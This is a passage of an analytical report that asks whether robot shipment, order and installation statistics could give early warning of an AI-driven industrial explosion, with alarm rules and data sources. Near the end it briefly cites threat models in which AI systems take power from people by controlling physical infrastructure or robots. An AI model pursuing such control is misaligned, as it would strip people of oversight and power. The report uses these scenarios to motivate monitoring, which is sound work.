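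On 30 November 2026, China also announced export controls on robots and their parts, effective 29 December. According to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026), they cover legged robots that exceed certain limits on weight, speed or range, and technology for dexterous hands. They also cover joints that combine a motor, reducer and electronics, if they are designed for those robots and exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A joint at both thresholds would weigh two kilograms and could hold a 20-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre arm.

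It is not yet clear how many humanoids the controls affect. Global Times mentions an exemption for some two-legged robots, whereas The Straits Times describes two-legged machines as a target. UBTECH expects no direct effect on its business. The bank Citi sees no immediate effect on China's humanoid supply chain, but thinks Unitree could be among the hardest hit because it earns over 40% of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The effect depends largely on how officials use their discretion. The commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

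American makers have more to lose if China refuses licences. Morgan Stanley estimated that one humanoid's actuators cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). For an earlier version of Optimus, the bank estimated that all the parts cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, Dir.bg reports. A price increase of that size could reduce shipments outside China even if robots had just become much more useful, and someone who followed only shipments would mistake the drop for weak demand.

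Export controls can also make demand look stronger than it is. The American magnet maker MP Materials is receiving requests for quotes from customers who could use much of the capacity of its planned new plant, according to MarketBeat's *MP Materials Sees Robotics Demand Grow as China Export Curbs*. The plant will raise the company's total capacity to 10,000 tons of magnets a year, enough for about 2.2 million humanoids if none went to other products. But its chief financial officer, Ryan Corbett, says robot makers are interested because relying on China has become too risky, so many may be replacing a supplier without planning to build more robots. The new plant isn't evidence of robot demand either, since the US Department of War has agreed to take everything it makes until commercial customers buy the capacity.

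## Whether AI is driving the growth

Companies buy robots and robot parts for many reasons unrelated to AI, and a rise in robot numbers is an early sign of AI-driven expansion only if AI caused it. AI could also raise robot sales without doing any physical work. For example, an AI boom brings orders for chips and servers, and the factories that make them buy ordinary robot arms. Other companies may buy humanoids now because they expect AI to make them useful later. The expansion that Davidson and Hadshar describe would need software that lets robots do jobs they could not do before.

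### Who bought factory arms in China

China accounted for nearly all of the world's growth in installations in 2025. The table's 2025 figures are the IFR's, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The 2024 figures for cars and metal come from the IFR (2025). The 2024 figure for electronics is calculated from its growth rate, and the row for everything else is the remainder.

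| Buyers in China | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Extra robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | about 83,100 | 96,400 | +16% | 13,300 |
| Car industry | 57,200 | 78,900 | +38% | 21,700 |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | +44% | 24,100 |
| Everything else | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | 0% | 0 |

Three industries that already bought many robots account for nearly all of the increase. If better software were opening up new kinds of work, installations should also have grown in industries with soft or irregular objects that ordinary robot arms handle poorly. *"Europe is moving ahead more slowly"* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in China fell by 37% in the food and drink industry and by 92% in textiles. Food and drink installations had risen by 86% the year before, however, and were still about 17% above their 2023 level. In the United States, the IFR reports 30% growth in the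 food industry and attributes it to demand for flexible automation, but that growth amounted to only about 700 extra robots.

Robot installations in metal and machinery almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, which is fast for an industry that has long bought robots. One reason could be software that lets an arm find a weld seam by camera, which would help small workshops because they rarely make the same part for long. Another could be cheap arms, as Chinese makers supplied 90% of this market in 2024. Installation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

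### Cars, ageing and policy

The rise in the car industry was partly a rebound. Its installations fell by 12% in 2024, so the 2025 total was about 21% higher than in 2023, or roughly 10% a year. Carmakers buy robots in bursts when they build or refit plants. The IFR says installations in Canada largely depend on this cycle, and car companies bought 47% of Canada's robots and 63% of Mexico's in 2024. In China they bought 22% of robots in 2025 but accounted for over a third of that year's growth. These headline figures do not separate battery plants from other factories, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from batteries.

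Ageing is the cause other than AI with the best statistical evidence. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) argues that younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so companies have more reason to automate when these workers become scarce. The paper tests this with the IFR's robot stocks for 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measures ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The measure extends to 2025 because a company that buys a robot has to consider the workers it will have over the robot's whole life.

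After allowing for region, income, population, schooling and the initial age mix, they estimate

extra robots per 1,000 industrial workers per year = 0.73 × ageing

with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure probably lies between 0.3 and 1.2. The ageing measure was about 0.20 higher in Germany than in the United States. Over the 21 years of the study, this gives

0.73 × 0.20 × 21 ≈ 3 robots per 1,000 workers

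which is about half of the difference in robot adoption between the two countries.

Automation could also affect a country's age mix, because young people move to places with jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the estimate using only the ageing predicted by birth rates from 1950 to 1984, which the robots of the 1990s could not have affected. The result was almost the same, at 0.78. They found no similar effect on computers or hand-operated machine tools, which makes it less likely that ageing countries simply invested more in everything. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

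This is good evidence that robot numbers can grow a great deal without advances in AI. But a workforce ages slowly, so ageing explains long-term growth much better than sudden jumps. It cannot explain why Chinese carmakers bought 12% fewer robots in one year and 38% more in the next.

The effect of industrial policy is harder to assess. Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. In Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026), the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, also names industrial modernisation and demographic change as causes. Both officials are well informed, but their association represents robot makers, and neither estimates how many robots companies would have bought without the policy. China's new five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, steers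 AI research towards robots and other physical uses. That will make it even harder to separate the effects of policy and AI, because state support could increase purchases of AI-controlled robots whether or not the AI works well.

It would help to know how many arms run learned control software, but the IFR's categories do not show which software a robot uses. Learned software works out an arm's movements from camera images and other sensor data, instead of repeating movements that an engineer has programmed. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* expects wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years, which implies that it is not yet common. The IFR could ask makers how many arms they ship with learned software, but this count would miss arms to which integrators or customers add it later.

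Based on the 2025 data, ordinary investment can explain the growth in factory robot arms without any contribution from AI. AI may still have added some growth in metalworking, and indirectly in electronics through demand for chips and servers.

### What buyers do with humanoids

Few people would buy a humanoid robot if they expected nothing from its software, so AI is part of the reason deployments are growing. But the robots may not be doing productive work, and those who track deployments disagree about how many are.

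Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, performance, data collection and research together made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechRepublic.

Counterpoint Research's figures for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37%. To reach 70%, Smart Analytics Global would have to include about half of the robots that Counterpoint Research lists under entertainment and research. That is quite possible if one firm sorts robots by what they do and the other by who buys them. For example, AgiBot's X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. A rented robot that dances at the opening of a shopping centre could be classed as entertainment because of what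 it does, or as commercial because a rental company bought it. Similarly, a robot that practises in a car-parts plant is collecting data, but its buyer is an industrial company.

Counterpoint Research's categories are more useful for early warning because they separate factories and warehouses from everything else. Factories and warehouses received 18% of shipments, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Both firms agree that the share of robots going to workplaces is rising.

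Even a robot in commercial use may save no labour. Chan describes a Beijing cleaning service whose robot folds clothes and changes rubbish bags but comes with a human cleaner. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chan that most humanoids are still "performative rather than functional".

Some companies buy humanoids mainly to keep up with competitors. In *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, Jacobs cites a Financial Times interview in which UBTECH's Michael Tam suggested that the carmaker BYD might worry about falling behind if Tesla put humanoids on its production lines. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis said that most deployments in China were state-funded pilots and concept tests.

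The Chinese state's role is also growing. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), two government bodies have started a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids and similar robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Ten thousand humanoids would be a fifth of the 50,000 that Counterpoint Research expects makers to ship this year.

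### Measured work in factories

Several companies have published figures on what their robots did at work. The table combines the figures in Xinhua's report and Jacobs's article with figures from three other sources. The BMW figures come from volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, the figures for the bearing maker ZhaoFeng from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, and the Xiaomi figures from Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*.

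| Robot and place | Job | Work done | Success | Speed | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal | 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, spread over 11 months | – | About 50 seconds a part | Figure AI and BMW |
| Leju's Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, spread over a year | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds, against 15 for a skilled worker | Probably the two companies |
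| UBTECH's Walker S2 | Carrying, stacking, inspecting | – | – | 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity | UBTECH |
| Two Xiaomi humanoids, Beijing | Fitting wheel nuts | Three hours | 90.2% | 76 seconds a car, the pace of the line | Xiaomi |
| G2, an electronics maker | Not specified | 2,283 tasks in eight hours | 100% | About 13 seconds a task | The robot's maker |
| G2, a seat-belt line | Tapping holes in metal | – | – | As little as 12.9 seconds, against 18 for a worker | Probably the maker |
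| Aitu's robot, garment factories | Separating pieces of fabric | – | 97%, for one fabric and product | – | Aitu |

The G2 is apparently made by AgiBot, although Xinhua calls the maker PIABOT. All of these figures seem to come from companies with an interest in the result, and no independent observer has checked them.

The robots worked few hours. Figure's robot worked for about 16% of the roughly 8,000 hours in eleven months, far less than the round-the-clock work that Davidson and Hadshar assume. At ZhaoFeng, loading 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each would take roughly 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably a total for the whole group of robots. The plant has adapted 15 of them to 15 workstations. If all 15 were there throughout, each averaged only 67 hours in the year. A skilled worker who needs 15 seconds a part could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

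The failure rates also matter more than they seem to. At 40 seconds a part, a robot loads 90 parts an hour, and a 2% failure rate means

90 × 0.02 = 1.8 failures an hour

If a person has to fix each failure, someone must stay nearby all day. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, the robot would have to succeed in 719 of 720 attempts, or 99.86% of the time. Xiaomi's robots, which the company's president, Lu Weibing, compared to interns, were much further from this rate. A line that finishes a car every 76 seconds makes about 142 in three hours, so if the 90.2% refers to cars, someone else had to finish the job on about 14 of them.

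The G2's eight hours without an error are the most impressive result. With no failures in 2,283 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.13% at 95% confidence (3 divided by 2,283), or about three failures a shift. On the seat-belt line, the G2 was also faster than a person, at least in its best cycles. But the maker presumably chose which trials to publicise, and each tested a single repetitive task. The robots at ZhaoFeng worked at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed, which fits UBTECH's estimate of 30% to 50% for the Walker S2. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

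A fixed arm can do this kind of loading in as little as 10 seconds, so a humanoid makes sense only where the work changes too often to set up an arm for it. Figure's robot did only one job at BMW, in an area that people had prepared for it. According to volny.centrum.cz, carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human workers, and nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a factory line paid for itself. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

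People close to these trials expect gradual progress. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, expects companies to test robots in individual processes until 2028 and to begin using them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030. City News Service reports that humanoids are unlikely to take over harder jobs in car plants, such as assembling wiring or painting, for at least eight years.

### What robot-control models can do

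Whether those timetables hold depends largely on general robot-control models, AI systems that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. AI-driven expansion depends on how well these models handle work they were not trained on. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of novelty, from an unfamiliar object in a familiar room to an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar place. Different papers test different kinds, so their results are hard to compare.

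*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence, which ran the tests itself. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts to fold shirts with a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot, controlled it remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. The model followed instructions well in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and could do some short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker.

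The robot could not do longer new tasks without help. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but it could load one into an air fryer if a person talked it through the steps. The team could then use these spoken instructions to train a higher-level model to direct the robot in the person's place. If this works in factories, companies could set up a robot for a new job much more cheaply than by programming it or collecting new demonstrations.

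Figure AI reported a harder test in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, finishing the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in only 9%. Figure ran this test itself too, but the large gap suggests that more such data could still bring substantial gains.

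Robots sometimes fail because they misunderstand the instruction, not because they move the arm badly. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on a real robot. The model succeeded in 95% of trials when it had to put a named object in a named place, but in none when the instruction required general knowledge, such as which object could fix a broken mug (the glue). The researchers' own system, which plans and directs a robot's actions, succeeded every time. With only 20 trials of each type, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, but the result suggests that better reasoning could fix this weakness without better hands.

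Scores in simulation are mostly lower:

- In *Zero-WAM* (2026), a new model averaged 47% on seven tasks that were not in its robot training data, while two rivals managed 17% and 11%.
- *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports 37% on a set of 120 unfamiliar tasks. Four other general models scored between 7% and 37%.
- *MESA* (2026) tried three models from Physical Intelligence that had trained on real robots, and none completed even 2% of the intermediate steps. The paper warns that this does not show how they would do in the real world, since they had no practice in that simulator.

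Correcting failures as they happen can greatly improve a robot's performance. *Zetta ζ* (2026) left a control model unchanged but added a layer that detects failures and tries to recover from them. Success on tasks with altered goals rose from 31–38% to about 90%. The layer had built up its corrections on those same tasks, so the result is better evidence of how quickly a robot can adapt than of how well it does on its first attempt. General-purpose language models may also help with planning, but they can be slow. In the *MESA* tests, GPT-6.1-Sol typically took 13 times as long to respond as the simulated robot took to move.

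In the factory trials, robots can succeed at least 98% of the time, but only on one narrow job. In the research results, general models can attempt many unfamiliar jobs, but they fail in somewhere between a fifth and nearly all of their attempts. A robot that succeeded in 56% of its tasks would need help almost every other time, whereas the loading job would require a 99.86% success rate to keep failures to one a shift. An AI-driven expansion would need robots that are reliable across many jobs, and none of these tests has shown that yet. Progress could still be quick, because a model that learns a new task in a few hours does not need to succeed on its first attempt.

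### Measures that would tie growth to AI

The best addition to the shipment figures would be hours of useful work, which AgiBot's proposed Worken measure would include. Makers could also report how long their robots run between human interventions. If 10,000 humanoids each worked 67 hours a year, as those at ZhaoFeng may have done, their total hours would about equal those of 76 robots working around the clock. An increase in hours per robot could therefore matter more than a doubling of shipments. The measure would have to count only robots with learned control, because ordinary robot arms already work long hours.

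The number of tasks each robot does would help separate AI from ordinary automation. An arm that does the same weld for ten years doesn't need AI, but a robot that loads parts in the morning and packs boxes in the afternoon probably does. The count should include only tasks the robot can switch between without an engineer. The Walker S2, for example, still needs a person to change its hand for different tasks. Makers could inflate the count by splitting one job into several, so the time it takes to set up a new job would be a useful check.

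Repeat orders are easier for outsiders to observe. A company may buy its first ten humanoids for publicity or as an experiment, but it is unlikely to buy hundreds more after a year unless they are useful. Orders from state-owned companies or investors in the robot maker are weaker evidence. Renault plans to have ten humanoids from the French company Wandercraft at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, according to volny.centrum.cz. Renault owns a stake in Wandercraft, so a similar order from a carmaker with no stake in the company would be stronger evidence.

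Robots making robots would be the most direct sign of an industrial explosion. Tracking the hours of human labour that go into each finished robot would measure this better than counting the robots in a robot factory, because a count would include ordinary welding arms. The hours would need to include labour at suppliers, since a factory can otherwise appear more automated by buying more finished parts. If those hours halved every year while output rose, robots would be close to expanding their own production. Robot makers would have this information long before anyone else, but so far they have little reason to publish it.

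## How much warning the numbers would give

Robot makers do not publish how much human labour goes into each robot, so for now any warning would have to come from figures outsiders can see. To compare these figures, suppose robots become able to do most manual work at the end of December 2027 and orders surge in January 2028. Denain and Rivière put their demand shock at the same date. The table gives estimates of when each series would first show the surge. These assume that publishers still follow the 2026 timetable and that Chinese makers need about two months to find a site and break ground.

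| Series | First figure to show the surge | Published | Months after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese robot orders | January to March 2028 | Late April 2028 | 4 |
| Component orders | Reducer makers' accounts for the same quarter | April or May 2028 | 4 to 5 |
| Construction starts in China | Satellite images of new sites | April or May 2028 | 4 to 5 |
| The IFR's forecast for 2028 | Robot makers' orders up to the summer | September 2028 | 9 |
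| China's monthly robot output | The months when new plants open, September to December 2028 | October 2028 to January 2029 | 10 to 13 |
| Humanoid shipment counts | Second half of 2028 | January 2029 | 12 to 13 |
| The IFR's count of installations | 2028 | September 2029 | 21 |
| Robot density | 2028 | November 2029 | 22 to 23 |

Orders and construction come first because output cannot grow much above its trend until new factories open. Makers of ordinary robot arms with spare capacity could raise output in the spring, but China's robot output was already growing by more than a quarter a year in 2026, so a modest acceleration would not stand out. Drones might be an exception, since Denain and Rivière point out that drone makers in Ukraine expanded before they had any large purpose-built factories. Drone output could therefore respond within the first year if the same AI made drones more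 useful.

Humanoid shipment counts appear quickly, but they would still take a year to show the surge. Denain and Rivière assume that makers will be shipping 200,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 and that, without a shock, this rate will double every nine months. Makers would then ship about 126,000 robots in the first half of 2028, or 137,000 to 153,000 (9% to 22% more) if growth matched the speed of the wartime cases. Two research firms' figures for the first half of 2026 differed by about 15%, so a gap of that size would not be clear evidence of a surge. In the second half of 2028, makers would ship about 200,000 robots without a shock, or 260,000 to 360,000 with one. That difference might be convincing, but Denain and Rivière expect makers to spend much of 2028 building capacity, so the real gap could be smaller.

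### What a delay costs

If a quantity doubles every T months, then during a lag of L months it multiplies by

growth missed = 2^(L/T)

The IFR's report of September 2029 would come 21 months after the shock. For robots that double every year, or every eight months, this gives

2^(21/12) ≈ 3.4

2^(21/8) ≈ 6.2

By the time a government learned of the surge from the IFR, there would therefore be between three and six times as many robots, or robot orders, as when the surge began. The table shows the same calculation for other lags.

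| Lag | Doubling in 8 years | Doubling in 12 months | Doubling in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Japanese orders) | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 months (humanoid shipments) | 1.09 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 21 months (IFR installations) | 1.16 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

At an eight-year doubling time, the IFR's delay costs almost nothing, which is why a yearly survey has served the industry well.

A late signal can still come before the most important effects. Denain and Rivière think companies could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Order figures from April 2028 would give 32 months' notice, and the IFR's installation figures would give 15. A company could do a lot in 15 months. A legislature that needed two years to pass a law would have enough time only if it acted on the order figures, which are less reliable evidence.

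### Signs before the orders

All of these series would start to change only after robots had become useful. Tests of what robots can do, and forecasts of those tests, might give earlier warning. Alongside Denain and Rivière's report, Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasts appear on the profile of the user exmateriae, who wrote the questions. Forecasters expect commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture on their own in November 2029 and a personal computer in February 2030. They expect general-purpose robots to build a small house in August 2032.

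These dates suggest that a shock at the end of 2027 would be early. If it came in 2030 instead, every date in the first table would shift later by the same amount and the lags would not change. Between 16 and 32 people answered each of the three questions, so the estimates are fairly weak evidence. But they can change on the day of an impressive demonstration, whereas shipment figures take months.

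Training data might also be worth tracking. The Business Times reports that China had 64 centres collecting data from humanoids by the end of April 2026, according to Interact Analysis. The largest, in Beijing, has 100 humanoids and can record 29,000 hours of data a year. Yao Maoqing, who runs a robot-data company linked to AgiBot, estimates that robots need at least tens of millions of hours of data before real deployment, and that only a few hundred thousand hours of good-quality data exist worldwide. If all 64 centres matched the largest, they would record about 1.9 million hours a year and take more than ten years to reach 20 million.

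Yao's company sells such data, so he has an interest in a high estimate. Simulation, videos of people and better learning methods could all reduce the amount needed. But a sudden rise in recorded hours, or a sharp fall in the hours a robot needs to learn a job, could come well before a surge in orders.

### Simple alarms

An alarm rule turns a series into a yes-or-no signal. The table shows how five rules perform on past data and on the surge of January 2028.

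| Rule | Record in the past decade | First alarm after the shock | Months after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments double within a year | On since the 2025 figures | Already on | – |
| Japanese orders rise by over 20% for two quarters | False in 2017 and 2021, on again in 2025 | July 2028 | 7 |
| Japanese orders double within a year | No alarms | April 2028 | 4 |
| World installations rise by over 30% | Borderline in 2017, false in 2021 | September 2029 | 21 |
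| World stock rises by over 15% | Borderline in 2021 | September 2030 | 33 |

The humanoid rule has been triggered for too long to be a useful warning. News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 508%, to about 18,000 robots, which implies a base of only about 3,000. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports even faster growth at the Chinese company PrimeBOT, which doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 14 days. At that rate it would make 130,000 robots a year, well over twice what Counterpoint Research expects from all makers in 2026. But PrimeBOT had begun deliveries on 1 October, and it was much more likely filling its first large batch of orders.

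The stock rule has the opposite problem. If installations began doubling every year in January 2028, companies would install about 1.05 million robots that year, roughly half as many again as the IFR's forecasts imply for 2027. The IFR would retire about 300,000 robots from 2016, so the stock would grow by

(1,050,000 − 300,000) / 5,980,000 ≈ 12.5%

This would not trigger the alarm. The stock would grow by about 25% in 2029, but the IFR would not publish that figure until September 2030. By then, a quantity that had doubled every year since the shock would be almost seven times as large. The rule isn't especially safe from false alarms either, because the stock grew by about 15% in the rebound of 2021.

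The rule that Japanese orders must double looks best, since it gives early warning with few false alarms. Also requiring orders to exceed their previous record would have prevented even the false alarm of 2010. But the rule might miss the surge, because it leaves out the Chinese companies that make nearly all humanoids. If customers wanted humanoids instead of arms, Japanese orders might rise only because factories needed arms to build the humanoids.

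### False alarms against lead time

How much a false alarm matters depends on how rare real surges are. Suppose a surge has a 5% chance of starting in any year. A rule catches 90% of surges but also goes off in 20% of ordinary years, about as often as the 20% rule for Japanese orders did in the past decade. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

Four alarms in five would be false. If the ministry waited for a second signal that was just as accurate and independent of the first, the chance would rise to

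(0.05 × 0.9²) / (0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 52%

The 5% is only an assumption. Robot statistics are seldom independent, because an ordinary investment boom raises orders for robot arms, machine tools and factories together, so two Japanese order series would add much less than these figures suggest. It would be better to pair Japanese orders with records of what humanoids do at work.

Watching more series without requiring them to agree makes matters worse. If a ministry followed 20 unrelated series and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one would be

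1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Company accounts are especially prone to this. Global Times reports that Siasun, an established Chinese maker of industrial robots, increased its revenue by 77% in the third quarter of 2026. With more than 140 humanoid makers in China alone, at least one company will nearly always be reporting similar growth.

How confident the ministry needs to be depends on the response. If acting in time would bring a benefit B and acting on a false alarm would cause a loss C, it should act once the chance of a real surge exceeds C / (B + C). Asking reducer makers about their order books takes little effort, so if the benefit could be 19 times the loss, any chance above 5% would justify asking. An emergency law that would do as much harm in a false alarm as good in a real surge needs a chance above 50%. The early, unreliable series are therefore good enough to start an inquiry, and the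 slower ones can inform decisions where a false alarm would do more harm.

### A combined rule

A better alarm would combine four conditions, each ruling out a different kind of false alarm. The thresholds below are rough and would need revision as the market grows.

| Condition | Threshold | Late 2026 | After a shock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 250,000 humanoids shipped in half a year | Not met: about 20,000 in the first half | January 2029 |
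| Growth | Shipments at least double in a year | Met | Already met |
| Useful work | Over half of new humanoids go to factories and warehouses, and buyers reorder | Not met: 18% | August 2028 at the earliest |
| Component expansion | Reducer makers build plants for over four times today's output | Not met | April or May 2028 |

The level has to be high because the counts disagree so much. Counterpoint Research expects about 50,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2026, while Global Times reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000. A threshold of 100,000 a year would be met on one count but not the other. A high level alone does not prove that there has been a shock, since on Denain and Rivière's trend half-yearly shipments would reach 250,000 by the first half of 2029 without one. Requiring growth as well excludes markets that are large but stagnant, and requiring useful work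 excludes robots bought for publicity or research.

The component condition uses capacity because gear sales are growing too fast from a small base to be informative. *Interact Analysis examines market outlook for gearboxes and geared motors* reports that makers of precision gearboxes earned only $16 million from humanoids in 2024. This revenue grew fivefold in about a year, to about $80 million. That would be about $5,000 for each of the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, which is plausible for a machine with 20 to 40 reducers. Machinery Market reports a projection that revenue will nearly double again in 2026. A rule based on doubling sales would have triggered a warning in 2025, even though gear makers still earned about twice as much from wheeled and other mobile robots.

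The ministry could issue a first warning once growth, useful work and component expansion all met their thresholds. In the scenario, this would happen in August 2028, about eight months after the shock. By then, a quantity that doubles every year would have grown by about 60%. The ministry could issue the full alarm in January 2029, when the level condition was also met. Only one of the four conditions holds now, so the rule would not have triggered a warning during the humanoid boom of 2025 and 2026.

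That is weak evidence for the rule, because thresholds are easy to fit to data one has already seen. There has also never been an industrial explosion, so nobody can measure how often the rule would miss one. It would be worth fixing the thresholds now, before the 2027 figures appear, and recording every alarm they produce.

### How an expansion could go unseen

The combined rule focuses on humanoids, but AI could expand production without them. If AI raised output by directing human workers, none of the four conditions would be met, and the change would appear only in figures such as output per factory worker.

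Humanoid counts also miss specialised machines. At a robot conference in Beijing, the company Robot++ showed machines that climb steel tanks on magnets to grind and inspect the welds. An engineer there told Global Times that they finish a 3,000-cubic-metre tank in four days, while workers need scaffolding and take between 15 days and a month. If the claim is right, these machines already save more labour than most humanoids. A humanoid count would also leave out Drexler's chains of simple devices, but orders for machine tools, steel production and industrial electricity use would still rise because the equipment must be built and powered.

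If a company keeps the robots it makes, as Tesla plans to do at first, its purchases of reducers and magnets would still reveal them. If it made its own reducers too, outsiders would have to judge from the size of its buildings and its electricity use. Requiring companies to report the robots they make, as well as those they sell, would close most of this gap.

Armies have the money to buy robots in large numbers and good reasons to hide how many they have. A comment on one of exmateriae's Metaculus questions gives 15,000 ground robots for Ukraine in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. Forecasters see a 25% chance that Russia or Ukraine will deploy a million in a single year before 2031. To grow from 30,000 in 2026 to a million in 2030, deployments would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year. Military demand can also cause a false alarm. Machinery Market reports that defence uses of precision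 gears are growing, so a reducer maker that triples its capacity may be supplying weapons makers. The component condition therefore needs figures on customers as well as output.

The numbers would be hardest to use if a government stopped publishing them, and losing China's would make most world totals unreliable. China's statistics bureau suspended the youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023, and it could do the same with robot output, particularly if the figures had military value. Other countries' import records and the sales of Japanese reducer makers would fill part of the gap. An alarm rule should also treat the sudden end of an important series as a reason to investigate, because otherwise a government with something to hide could prevent an alarm by withholding its figures.

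### Who could collect better data

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal to track robot fleets as an indicator of AI risk. Cotra and Lee come closest in their discussion of how many capable robots AI systems would need before they could do without people, but they do not propose a way to monitor the number. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, does not design a monitoring system either, but it gives two reasons to want one. Many ways in which AI could take power from people involve control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial expansion could bring that danger sooner. A country that led in AI and robotics could also gain a decisive military advantage.

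China has gone furthest in practice. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a national register that gives each humanoid a 29-character code for its country, maker, model and serial number. Makers must register every humanoid they sell or deploy in China, under the rule "no code, no market access". By late May 2026, more than 100 companies had issued codes for over 28,000 robots. A later Xinhua report adds that anyone who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the code to the robot and retest the robot. The officials in charge say wide adoption is still to come.

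If the industry ministry published the number of new codes every month, the counts could show whether Chinese makers shipped about 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 or more than 40,000. The register might even measure useful work, since News Ghana says it logs what each robot is used for, along with joint wear and battery health. A robot that works all day wears out its joints faster than one in a showroom, so even an average wear rate would help indicate how heavily the robots are used. However, the register is meant for safety and liability, and the ministry has no obligation to share such figures. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* notes that the United States and Europe have no equivalent.

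The United States monitors imports instead. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began an investigation under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It covered robots, machine tools, industrial ovens and laser cutters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026). That range is useful for early warning because it includes much of the specialised equipment that robot counts omit. On 28 October 2026, President Trump declared the imports a threat but imposed no tariffs. He ordered trade talks, with an update due around 26 April 2027. The law firm Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) says the department will keep monitoring imports in the meantime.

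Import data would show a rise in American robot purchases fairly well, since the country imports most types of robot, but it would be worse at showing a rise in American production. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) reports that US makers of robots and industrial machinery have unused capacity. They could therefore increase production for a while without importing more finished robots or starting construction on a new plant.

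Another American rule may produce better information. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and quadrupeds, unless the Department of War approves them. Mintz reports that applicants must submit plans for making robots in the United States and disclose their supply chains. Officials could add up these plans to spot new factories before construction starts, but they would learn little about companies that already build everything in the United States.

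The remaining Metaculus questions are a supplement that takes little effort to track. Forecasters give a 60% chance that a government or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. That sum would buy about 22 million humanoids at Unitree's average price in 2025, so the project would be a strong signal in itself. Forecasters also expect Chinese companies to ship 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, which would make Chinese suppliers' accounts more important to follow.

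Small groups of forecasters can produce strange numbers, though. The older Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers only robots for domestic tasks sold before 2031, and 23 forecasters put the total at 3.47 million. IDC's growth path implies only about a million humanoids for all uses between 2025 and 2030. The forecasters may be giving weight to a breakthrough that IDC ignores, or may have updated their answers too rarely.

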